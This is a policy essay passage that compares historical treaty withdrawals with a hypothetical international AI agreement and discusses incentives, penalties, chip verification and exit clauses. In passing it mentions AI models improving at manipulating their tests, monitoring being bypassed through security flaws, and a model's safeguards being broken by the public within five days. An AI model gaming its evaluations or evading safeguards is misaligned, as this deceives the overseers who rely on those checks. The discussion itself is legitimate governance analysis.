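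The quarrel became a crisis over a second treaty, signed in London in April 1930, which limited cruisers and other smaller warships. Japan accepted a 10:10:6 ratio in heavy cruisers and about 70% of American tonnage in the smaller warships as a whole, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Kato, by then chief of the naval staff, tried to persuade the emperor to block the treaty. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi argued that without a compromise Japan would face an arms race it could not win. He got the treaty approved, and six weeks later a gunman shot him. He died the following year, and Kato's faction gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

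Meanwhile the balance was about to shift against Japan. The United States had not built everything the treaties allowed, so Japan's fleet was stronger relative to America's than the treaty ratios provided. Under the London compromise, Japan's heavy cruiser strength would be 72% of America's in 1935, then decline as the United States finished its ships, the last of them in 1938. In 1934 Congress approved more than a hundred new ships over eight years. Building up to the treaty limits broke no promise, but Japanese admirals could see that their bargaining position would soon be worse, which is close to the commitment problem that Powell describes.

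Japan now demanded parity, with a "common upper limit" for all three navies. Carl Vinson, who chaired the naval committee of the US House of Representatives, replied in November 1934 that if Tokyo wrecked the treaty, he would seek money for five American ships for every three that Japan laid down (the United Press Association's *America and Japan*). Three weeks later the Privy Council in Tokyo approved leaving the treaty. The news caused "great rejoicings", and naval authorities sent it by wireless to their squadron commanders (the United Press Association's *Denounced by Japan*).

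Ambassador Hirosi Saito delivered the notice on 29 December. Its one-sentence text, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), gives no reason. Japan explained in an accompanying message, published as *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, that it wanted to end the ratio system. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, saying it wanted to keep the negotiations as friendly as possible, but none of them would.

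Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1934) answered for the United States in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*. He said that nations should have equal security, and that countries with different defensive needs did not need equal armaments to get it. One American official, in a telegram the State Department later published, advised against punishing Japan for using a legal right. The treaty required two years' notice, so it stayed in force until the end of 1936. Japanese delegates walked out of the last naval conference on 15 January of that year.

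After leaving the treaty, Japan began building the battleship *Yamato* in 1937, at nearly twice the old 35,000-ton limit for a single ship. For a few years its fleet had the 70% of American strength that Kato had wanted. But American shipyards were catching up, and by 1941 Japanese planners expected the ratio to fall to about 30% by 1944, which became an argument for attacking before then.

On payoffs alone, Japan should have stayed in the treaty. Hamaguchi had reached that conclusion in 1930, and Vinson's threat strengthened the case, since leaving would bring Japan the same ratio at a higher price and free the United States to fortify its islands. Japan's exit is easier to explain by its officers' concern with rank and their victory over the civilians. The other members had also lost some interest in the treaty. In the 1920s most governments thought cutting arms spending would make them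 richer, but by the mid-1930s building warships looked like a way out of the Depression. Neither Roosevelt nor the British prime minister put much personal effort into saving the treaty.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), only states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep such weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire them and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament. A member may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea joined in December 1985 and had eighteen months to conclude an inspection agreement, but took more than six years.

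By then North Korea was behind South Korea in almost every respect that mattered to it. South Korea was far richer and had the protection of the United States. North Korea had lost its Soviet subsidies, and Moscow and Beijing had both opened diplomatic relations with Seoul.

Inspectors entered North Korea in 1992. The government said it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams, but samples soon indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected the country had stored undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

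North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. Under a 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and the United States promised to arrange two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The reactors fell years behind schedule. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

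Many governments reject that argument. As Finke notes, the United States still considers North Korea bound by the treaty and in breach of it. The dispute has made little practical difference. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006 and its sixth in 2017, under increasingly heavy sanctions. No other state has left the NPT.

Within a year of getting in, inspectors caught North Korea in a false declaration, and it threatened to leave the treaty instead of correcting it. The same could happen with an AI agreement, since a government that expects inspectors to expose its secret project has a reason to leave first. The 1994 deal also shows how hard it is to pay a lagging state over many years. The reactors were probably late and North Korea had probably cheated, so each side had a complaint against the other.

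### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions but not on those of developing countries, including China. Canada promised to keep its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 at 6% below the 1990 level. By 2009, its emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level, or roughly a quarter higher than the level it had promised.

Canada was behind its own target, but it wasn't a poor or weak country trying to catch up with a leader. Some of its competitors had no limits, above all the United States, which buys most of Canada's exports and never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. But President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, and Canada ratified it the following year anyway, so the United States' absence alone can't explain why Canada later left. By 2011 the oil sands had grown, a Conservative government with little liking for the protocol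 had taken office, and the deadline was near.

On 12 December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada was leaving the Kyoto Protocol. He said that buying enough foreign emission credits to comply would cost about C$14 billion, or C$1,600 per family, and that the protocol could not work without the United States and China. That sum was a little under 1% of Canada's annual GDP. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. Canada avoided this because its exit took effect sixteen days before the first period ended.

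The penalty had an obvious weakness: it applied only to countries that stayed in the agreement. No other country withdrew after Canada did, though Japan and Russia refused new targets for the years after 2012. Canada joined the Paris Agreement in 2016.

The Canadian case may be closer to AI than the naval one in that the government had promised a result that depended on oil companies, power stations and drivers, and never imposed policies strong enough to achieve it. A government that agrees to an AI limit and then fails to restrain its companies could also find leaving easier than complying.

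### When the stronger state leaves

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is a useful check on the idea that states leave agreements out of resentment at being behind, since the weaker party wanted to keep it. The treaty, signed in 1972, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to defending two sites each against long-range missiles, and from 1974 only one. If neither side could block a counterattack, neither could gain by striking first, and neither needed to build more missiles to get through the other's defences. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice.

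By 2001 Russia had taken on the Soviet Union's obligations under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but its economy was much smaller. American interceptors had improved, and Washington was increasingly worried about missiles from countries such as North Korea. On 13 December 2001 Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw. Finke records that he said the treaty hindered the government in protecting Americans from missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states.

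At first the exit seemed to do the United States little harm. President Vladimir Putin called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an older treaty that had never come into force, but the two countries had already signed a new one that reduced their deployed warheads. The longer-term results are harder to judge. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past American defences and described them as a response to the American exit, though Russia might have built some of them anyway. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, far too few to stop a full Russian attack.

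Russia had good reason to want the treaty, which held back a richer rival in a technology where Russia would struggle to compete. The United States left because it valued its own freedom to develop that technology more than Russia's restraint. This closely resembles Aarne and Petrie's model, in which a lagging state is eager for an equal treaty and a leader with a large enough advantage refuses it.

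### When the rival never joined

Members of the 1997 landmine ban, the Ottawa Convention, promise never to use anti-personnel mines and to destroy their stocks. More than 160 states joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not. Finland joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. No member had left before 2025.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all border Russia and are much weaker than it is, at least without their allies. That was already true when they joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but they came to see the danger as greater after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines there on an enormous scale. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the treaty. Finland announced its own plan to leave two weeks later, and all five had given notice by the end of August.

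The exit clause probably encouraged them to hurry. A member can leave six months after giving notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it has to wait until the conflict is over. The clause was meant to keep the ban in force when armies would most want to break it, but it also gives a country that fears an invasion a reason to leave before anyone attacks. Ukraine was already at war, so it could not leave until the war ended. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention, and several members objected that the convention does not allow this.

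The ban still has about 160 members after the five exits. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay. A dangerous outsider can therefore give members a strong reason to leave, but governments facing the same outsider can disagree about how much the banned weapon would help.

The five countries accepted an unequal position for years and left when they thought it might make them lose a war. Resentment of their rank had little to do with their decision. A coalition of democracies that limits AI without China could lose members for the same reason if a Chinese system suddenly looked threatening, even if every member had joined sincerely.

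### Why states stayed in the Montreal Protocol

Governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. They later agreed to stop using them almost entirely. Poorer countries were slower to commit because they used few CFCs but expected to need many more as their people bought refrigerators, and because rich countries had caused most of the damage.

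Three provisions of the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries reasons to join. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person could delay its reductions by ten years. From 1990 a fund paid the extra costs of switching to other chemicals, and it has since approved more than $4 billion. Members also stopped trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers as membership grew. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had agreed to create the fund.

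Members can leave the Montreal Protocol on a year's notice once they have been bound for four years, but none has. Their production of CFCs has fallen by about 99%, and the ozone layer is recovering. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions dropped again after the reports. The breach went unnoticed for about six years, even though anyone with the right instruments could measure the gas in the open air. The protocol survived because China had no wish to leave and the cheats could not use the delay to dominate anyone.

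The Montreal Protocol had advantages besides its delays, money and trade restrictions. Chemical companies such as DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could make and sell the replacements. The United States expected to gain even if it cut its own use alone, because the cost was small compared with the benefit of preventing skin cancers. This one success therefore doesn't show that the same provisions are enough to hold an agreement together, or how well they would have worked on a reluctant superpower.

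### What statistics on exits add

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) used news reports and archives to find 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022. This works out to three or four a year across all countries, and the number has not been rising. They argue that leaving is usually a way of bargaining. A dissatisfied government first tries to change an organisation from within, then threatens to leave, and only rarely does so. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats.

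The United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union in 2018 and withdrew the threat after it won better terms. North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked similarly. A lagging state that threatens to leave an AI agreement may therefore want a larger share more than it wants to leave.

They also find that countries whose power is declining are more likely to leave, because they expect to have less influence later, while rising countries have a reason to wait. This complicates the account of the lagging state, because the state most likely to leave in the invented example was catching up. If that state's chance of winning alone will rise from 20% to 35% next year, it can wait and then demand a share of 0.78 instead of 0.56. The danger may be greatest when a state that has been catching up expects to start falling back, a description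 that fits the Japanese navy in 1934 quite well.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that countries are more likely to leave an organisation when their preferences have drifted from those of other members. Nationalism and populism do not reliably predict exits. Countries are no more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement powers, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants AI inspections. However, governments that dislike strong enforcement tend not to join such organisations in the first place.

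In a related study of 532 organisations, von Borzyskowski found that withdrawals generally do not destroy an organisation, though the loss of founding members can hasten its end. The exit of an economically powerful state seems to help an organisation survive, often because the organisation reforms or the state comes back. These findings are hard to apply to an AI agreement led by the United States and China, because both would be founders and economically powerful. Such an agreement could also lose its purpose if one of them left, even if it kept its offices and staff.

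These statistics also describe a different kind of agreement from most of the cases above. The dataset covers organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, whereas the ABM Treaty had two parties and the Washington treaty had no secretariat. A government can leave a tropical timber organisation without worrying that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage, so the average exit is weak evidence about the exits that matter most for AI.

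### What six cases cannot prove

The six cases were chosen to study why states leave treaties, so the five exits among them don't show how often an AI agreement would fail. Exits are rare overall. The United Nations Treaty Series records 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010 and only 572 unilateral exits.

The low overall rate isn't much of a guide either, because many treaties require only what governments would have done anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in 1996 about the good record of compliance with international agreements. A strict AI limit would require far more of governments than an ordinary treaty does. States that expected to break it might also refuse to sign, and a list of treaties leaves out every agreement that failed at the signing stage.

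Counting exits also misses members that stay and cheat. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a member, as President Boris Yeltsin of Russia later acknowledged. Others neglect their duties. Finke reports that by September 2025 only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted climate plans due that February. An AI agreement could fail in the same ways without losing any members.

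Even a well-documented case can support opposite lessons. After the Second World War, the American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the interwar naval treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. Many Japanese concluded that the treaty limits had served Japan well and that it might have avoided war if its politicians had stood up to the admirals. Both views rest on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. So do claims that the US exit from the ABM Treaty caused Russia's new weapons or that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because of its fund.

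A few cases can still show that a general claim is wrong. The United States was not lagging when it left in 2002, so lagging states are not the only ones that leave. Nearly every non-nuclear state has long stayed in the NPT, so unequal treaties can last. These cases can't show how likely either outcome is for AI.

### How AI differs from the older cases

AI changes much faster than anything these treaties limited. The 35,000-ton limit on battleships still made sense after fourteen years, but the computing power used to train the leading AI models grew about 1.5-billion-fold over a recent fourteen-year period, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). North Korea had already produced plutonium when it left the NPT, and it still needed more than three years to test a weapon. Finke notes that one developer completed a frontier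 data centre in about four months. Other members would therefore have less time to respond if a state left an AI agreement. Violations could also go unnoticed for too long, since scientists took six years to notice illegal CFC-11, and several generations of AI models could appear in that time.

About half of the countries that leave an international organisation later return, but this is less reassuring for an AI agreement because AI develops quickly. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, under Ronald Reagan and came back in 2003 to an institution that still did much the same work. A state that left an AI agreement for two years might return as the leader in AI, or might already have helped cause the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent.

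In the arms treaties, governments controlled the weapons even when private companies built them. The Washington treaty covered private shipyards by banning oversized warships built "by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" any member, and its size limits also applied to ships built for foreign customers. Some shipbuilders still disliked arms control. In 1929 the lobbyist William Shearer sued three American shipbuilders for money he said they owed him, partly for his work at the failed Geneva naval conference of 1927.

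AI companies have far more at stake than those shipbuilders did, and they understand their products better than the officials who would regulate them. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the formal conditions for relaxing a limit, whether or not the danger has passed. The comparison with the Montreal Protocol is also discouraging, because DuPont could replace one chemical with another, while a company barred from training a better model has no obvious substitute to sell except more use of the models it already has.

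AI capability is also much harder to count than ships. The Washington treaty lists, by name and tonnage, the capital ships that each navy could keep. Japan still cheated on smaller ships, declaring its *Mogami*-class cruisers at 8,500 tons when they were at least a thousand tons heavier. But no country could hide a battleship fleet for long or double its strength overnight with a better idea.

Al Ramiah and colleagues favour limits on computing power because inspectors can count it, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities may miss the ones nobody has thought of. Because better algorithms will make any fixed threshold out of date, they want experts to revise it regularly, tightening the limit when a new model matches an older one with less computation. The naval limits also had to be revisited. Once navies could no longer compete freely in battleships, they put more effort into cruisers,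 submarines and aircraft carriers, and diplomats had to meet again in Geneva and London to negotiate over other classes of ship. Each conference gave the Japanese officers who hated the ratio another chance to attack it.

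## Writing terms that keep a lagging state in

Negotiators can decide what a lagging state gains by staying in an agreement, what it loses by leaving, how the other members check on it and how it may leave, but not how fast AI develops or how much a government minds being second. In the invented example, a state with a 20% chance of winning a race and a share of 0.5 does better by leaving (0.544) than by staying (0.490). The other members could keep it in by raising its share to about 0.555 or by imposing a penalty of about 0.054 for leaving.

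### Money, models and computing power

Money is the simplest thing to offer, and the Montreal fund is a good precedent. According to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund for AI. The paper notes that markets have already spread some consumer AI widely, but poorer countries also need finance, technical support and investment in the infrastructure that runs advanced systems.

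Someone has to pay for the terms that keep a lagging state in an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that executives of AI companies hold much of their wealth in shares, and that no American government would want to crash the stock market by stopping those companies from profiting. It also lists benefit sharing as a drawback for the United States of bringing allies into a joint AI project.

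Members could share AI itself instead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes this as a way to attract states behind the frontier. It cites a suggestion by Claire Dennis and others that leading states might also benefit, because sharing could increase their portion of the world market. But sharing would also make the lagging state more dependent on the leader. Such dependence alarmed European governments when Washington suspended access to Anthropic's models.

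In these proposals, sharing is mainly a reason to join. Sharing may also strengthen a member that later leaves, depending on what that member can keep.

| What members share | What a leaver keeps | Help in a race |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Whatever it has received | Some, if it buys chips or hires researchers |
| Use of a model over the internet | Only the answers it has saved | A little, through distillation |
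| Computing power in another country | Nothing, once the host cuts it off | Little |
| Chips on its own territory | The chips, unless others can lock them | A lot |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Everything | Possibly most of what it needs |

Suppose a benefit raises the lagging state's share from 0.5 to 0.6. Staying is then worth 0.588, which is 0.044 more than leaving. But each percentage point added to the state's chance of winning raises the value of leaving by about 0.014, so the state will still leave if the benefit also raises that chance by more than about three points. Chips or model weights could easily do that. The leader should therefore prefer benefits it can take back, though the lagging state will prefer ones it can keep.

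Roussel and colleagues' model gives an idea of how much the power to take benefits back matters. In the earlier case, with a capability gap of 0.2 and a penalty of 2 for losing control, the lagging state raced while the leader paused. Suppose a state that loses safely now gets a fixed fraction of the prize, whether or not it paused. By their formulas, the lagging state joins the pause once that fraction reaches 34%. If the leader gives a share only to a state that has paused, 10% is enough.

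The payment would come after the leader had won, when the lagging state could no longer enforce it. The promise would be more believable if the lagging state had some control over the leader's chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips that lock unless their owner regularly installs an update signed by several states. If the lagging state were one of the signatories, it could refuse to sign until it received what the leader had promised. They mention that some people might welcome this as a way to secure a fair distribution of benefits. They also warn that a state that had found a way around the locks on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

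The MIRI draft lets members keep running AI chips as long as inspectors can confirm that the use is safe, which Scher and colleagues describe as a positive incentive. But under Article XIII, members get no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. A lagging state without frontier companies may therefore gain little from permission to use chips if it has few of them and no good model to run.

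### Limits that let the lagging state catch up

Members could set limits that hold back the leader more, instead of paying the lagging state. The Montreal Protocol did something similar when it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. An AI agreement could set a ceiling that the leader has already reached and let others rise to it. The MIRI draft comes closer to freezing the current ranking, because it lets companies keep using models that nobody else would be allowed to train.

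In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) suggested that the two governments agree on warning signs instead of a permanent speed limit. The signs might include AI doing more AI research on its own or models getting better at manipulating their tests. When these signs appeared, developers would slow or pause specified kinds of work. If each country had to slow down only when its own systems showed the signs, the leader would probably slow down first. That might appeal to China and draw objections from the United States.

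Catching up can also make an agreement less stable for a while. With the values used above, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give three outcomes as the gap closes:

| Capability gap | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.17 | The leader pauses and the lagging state races |
| 0.03 to 0.17 | Both race |
| Below 0.03 | Both may pause, or both may race |

When the gap is in the middle range, the lagging state is close enough to hope to win by racing, and letting it try has become too risky for the leader. A clause that closes the gap slowly would keep both states in this dangerous range for longer. The leader could shorten that period by handing over technology all at once, but sharing of this kind helps a defector most. The states in the model choose only once, so it can't show whether a firm timetable with inspections would keep them in the agreement during that period.

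### Tariffs and the loss of chips

The best-known plan for penalties comes from climate economics. A country acting alone considers only the damage it suffers itself, so it cuts its emissions too little. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimated that countries acting separately would set carbon prices averaging about 12% of the efficient level. He proposed a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

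Nordhaus calls the tariff an external penalty because it comes from outside the original problem. An internal penalty uses only the actions that are part of that problem, such as polluting more when a partner does. For AI, the obvious internal penalty is to start racing, which endangers the state that imposes it. A tariff or a chip ban lets members punish a defector without adding to the danger.

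Like Barrett, he found that stable coalitions achieve little without penalties, but that a fairly low tariff was enough to get most countries to join if the target price was at most $50 a ton of carbon dioxide. Stricter limits therefore need larger penalties, and a strict AI limit could require a much larger sacrifice than a carbon price does. In the invented example, the penalty of 0.054 is about 11% of what staying is worth to the state. If those units were income, the penalty would be about twice the loss that IMF economists expected in many countries from technological decoupling.

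Members may also hesitate to impose the penalty, since a tariff hurts their own consumers and exporters. If there is only an even chance that they will impose it, the penalty has to be twice as large to keep the lagging state from leaving. The required penalty rises much further if that state has a better chance of winning.

| Chance of winning outside (invented) | Certain penalty that keeps the state in at a share of 0.5 | Penalty needed if members impose it half the time |
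|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.054 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 35% | 0.27 | 0.54 |

A state that wins the race may be too powerful to punish. Suppose members can penalise it only if it loses and there is no catastrophe. If its chance of winning is 20%, they can penalise it 68% of the time, and a penalty of about 0.08 is enough to keep it in the agreement. If its chance is 35%, they can penalise it 55% of the time, and the penalty would have to be 0.49. That is more than the 0.3 they can take from a losing state, so no penalty of this kind would keep it in.

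A chip ban avoids this difficulty because it takes effect before anyone has won. If losing its suppliers would lower the state's chance of winning from 35% to 20%, the threat deters as much as a guaranteed penalty of 0.217. The MIRI draft relies on such a ban, with export controls on both AI chips and the equipment that makes them. But a government that plans to leave can stockpile chips first. The threat also gives it a reason to develop its own chip industry, as China has been doing. And a ban does nothing to keep the United States in the agreement, because the United States and its allies control much of the supply.

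Harsh penalties for leaving can also keep states from joining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members offer a state a share of 0.6, and the state sees a 30% chance that its prospects will later improve, raising its chance of winning from 20% to 35%. Staying out is then worth 0.609 on average, while joining is worth 0.640 if the state can leave freely once its prospects improve. A penalty for leaving has to be at least 0.173 to keep the state in at that point, but any penalty above about 0.103 makes joining worth less than staying out, so the state would not sign.

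Nordhaus's club avoids that problem because the tariff falls on every country outside it, including those that never joined. This works only if the club's markets are large enough to matter to outsiders. A state that sees the club as a coalition against it may also prefer to organise a rival club, and Beijing's reaction to Amodei's plan suggests that China might.

### What inspectors can check

Chips are the easiest part of an AI project to check, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Scher and colleagues would look for existing chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence work. In a monitored data centre, inspectors could watch the traffic between chips and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. With 2025 methods, training models needed far faster connections between chips than using them to answer users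 did. Members could therefore allow only slow cables between chips, which would let a data centre run models but not train large ones. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Aarne and Petrie would add checks at the factory. If testers take apart one chip in every thousand, the chance of catching at least one of *n* tampered chips is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 10% for 100 chips, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. These checks would probably expose a secret project that needed thousands of altered chips, but a spy who wanted to copy a powerful model might need to compromise only one device.

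The lagging state also has to trust the equipment, which is hard if the leader's companies designed it. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that each bloc could build the sealed enclosure around the other's chips, since it would want that seal to be strong. Alternatively, each chip could carry two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock if they disagreed.

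Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to detect the training of a new AI than to confirm that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they thought this was tolerable because it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up that research much. That judgment looks out of date now that Amodei has said AI is accelerating the development of its own successors.

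Remote monitoring isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues expect that chip owners could bypass it by exploiting security flaws in current technology, so inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to stay switched off. A few researchers with ordinary computers could also work on better algorithms without being noticed. Governments will want gentler checks at military and intelligence data centres. The draft agreement allows them, though Scher and colleagues admit that unequal checks could make it look unfair.

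Wagman argues that perfect verification is impossible and that members should aim to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that complying is the better choice. The last column of the penalty table gives one measure of how severe the consequences must be. A state that expects to escape punishment half the time needs to face twice the penalty of a state that is certain to be punished, whether it expects inspectors to miss the violation or members to let it pass.

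### False alarms

More sensitive checks catch more cheating but also raise more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors catch a real breach 90% of the time and raise a false alarm in 5% of the years when a state complies. If there is a 10% chance that the state is cheating in any given year, a third of all alarms are false. If the chance is only 2%, nearly three quarters are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of cheating when members usually comply.

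This is a serious problem for an agreement in which any detected breach starts a permanent race. With a 5% rate of false alarms, two states that both obey have only a 36% chance of avoiding one for ten years. Wrongful penalties also make membership less attractive. With a share of 0.6, the lagging state is only 0.044 better off staying than leaving, so a 15% chance of a wrongful sanction that left it 0.3 worse off would be enough to make it leave.

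The procedure in the MIRI draft is meant to delay punishment of a suspected violator, though only by days. A member facing an accusation must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the executive council then calls an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Both the accuser and the accused approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the council finds a violation, it can start with extra monitoring before it calls for sanctions.

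But inspections need the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites, while a smaller member without a seat could not. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's Executive Council vote to stop it. The draft also lets a member with "credible evidence" use sabotage or even military force as a last resort. The council reviews the action only afterwards, so its review could not prevent an action based on wrong evidence.

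An agreement might survive a small violation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the offender could accept more intrusive checks for a while to rebuild trust. They acknowledge that this would be hard, because discovering one secret data centre makes everyone wonder how many others there are.

### How hard it should be to leave

An easy exit makes joining less risky. In the earlier example, joining was worth 0.640 to a state that could leave freely and 0.588 to one that a heavy penalty would keep from leaving. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) calls a withdrawal clause a kind of insurance against other members leaving or circumstances changing. It credits Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) with the idea that a fairly long notice period is especially attractive. Such a period lets a state leave while protecting it from another member's sudden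 exit.

The drawback of allowing exit is that members promise less when they know any of them may leave. In the economic model of *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation, but never so far that no member would ever want to leave. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* treats the cost of exit as one of the concessions governments trade when they bargain with a rising state. A leading state that wants strict limits might therefore have to offer a rising rival an easier way out, which the rival might later use.

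The MIRI draft and the proposal by Finke come down on different sides of this problem.

| | MIRI draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events that threaten supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| What a leaver gives up | Its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Nothing specified |
| After it leaves | Members may still act against dangerous AI work there | No continuing limits specified |
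| Length of the agreement | Unlimited | 5 years, then agreed conditions for relaxing the limits |

Finke chose four months so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of a state outside the agreement. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, and that the outside state has obtained enough chips to train a model at the legal limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is twelve months, but one developer finished a frontier facility in about four. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

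Four months is a short notice period for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied. The general law of treaties sets a default of twelve months, according to *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016), though more than half of the agreements in a later sample by Koremenos depart from it.

Construction times offer less protection against a member that leaves, because it may already have data centres full of chips doing permitted work and could switch them to training as soon as its notice expired. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang" and warn that it could make the race after a breakdown very fast. A lagging member could also use the four months to prepare, though so could everyone else.

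To deal with the overhang, the MIRI draft requires a departing state to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before its twelve months are up. After it leaves, the other members may still sabotage or attack any work there towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these duties go further than any they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves, is a distant precedent.

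If a state obeyed these terms, its chance of winning would fall to almost zero. Leaving would then be worth at most about 0.255 in the invented example, so a share of 0.26 would keep it in. But a government that wanted to race would be unlikely to start by giving up its chips. It would expel the inspectors, as North Korea did, or cheat while still a member. The article would then give other states a clear legal reason to respond, but it would not prevent the breach.

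Scher and colleagues list measures that don't depend on the leaver's good faith. Each side could install a switch that could permanently shut down the other's chips, or members could place important data centres in third countries that could seize them. These measures would do more than any notice period to keep a lagging state in. They would also give its rival a weapon if relations broke down for some other reason, so the states most likely to leave may be the least willing to accept them.

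A long withdrawal period can shorten a state's absence from an agreement if its government changes its mind. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's terms kept the country in until November 2020, and it rejoined under Biden 107 days later. When Trump withdrew again in 2025, the initial three-year bar on giving notice had expired, so the exit took only a year. The delay worked the first time because the United States chose to respect it and climate policy could wait, but AI changes a great deal in three years.

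Omitting the withdrawal clause wouldn't fully prevent a state from leaving. The law of treaties may allow withdrawal after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, though legal scholars disagree about how far this applies. Finke thinks an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members could plausibly count as such a change.

### Deciding when the limits end

A lagging state may accept second place for five years more readily than permanently. A fixed term also makes the leader's promises easier to believe, because the leader has to keep them only until the term ends. But Finke notes that developers who expect the limits to expire will use the time to prepare. The leader will probably be able to prepare more.

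Finke would therefore use the five years to work out when it would be safe to continue. Members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the computing limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. He took the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before they agreed on cuts. Because AI develops much faster, he would impose the restrictions from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them to be settled later.

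Good conditions for lifting the limits are hard to write. A count of AI accidents is easy to check, but a state that wanted to prolong the limits could cause some, and a period with few accidents under the limits is weak evidence of what would happen after they were lifted. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict. Members could also demand that a capable model withstand determined attempts to make it produce harmful output. In one test that Finke describes, a system held up fairly well through 3,000 hours of attempts, but when its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people broke it completely within five days.

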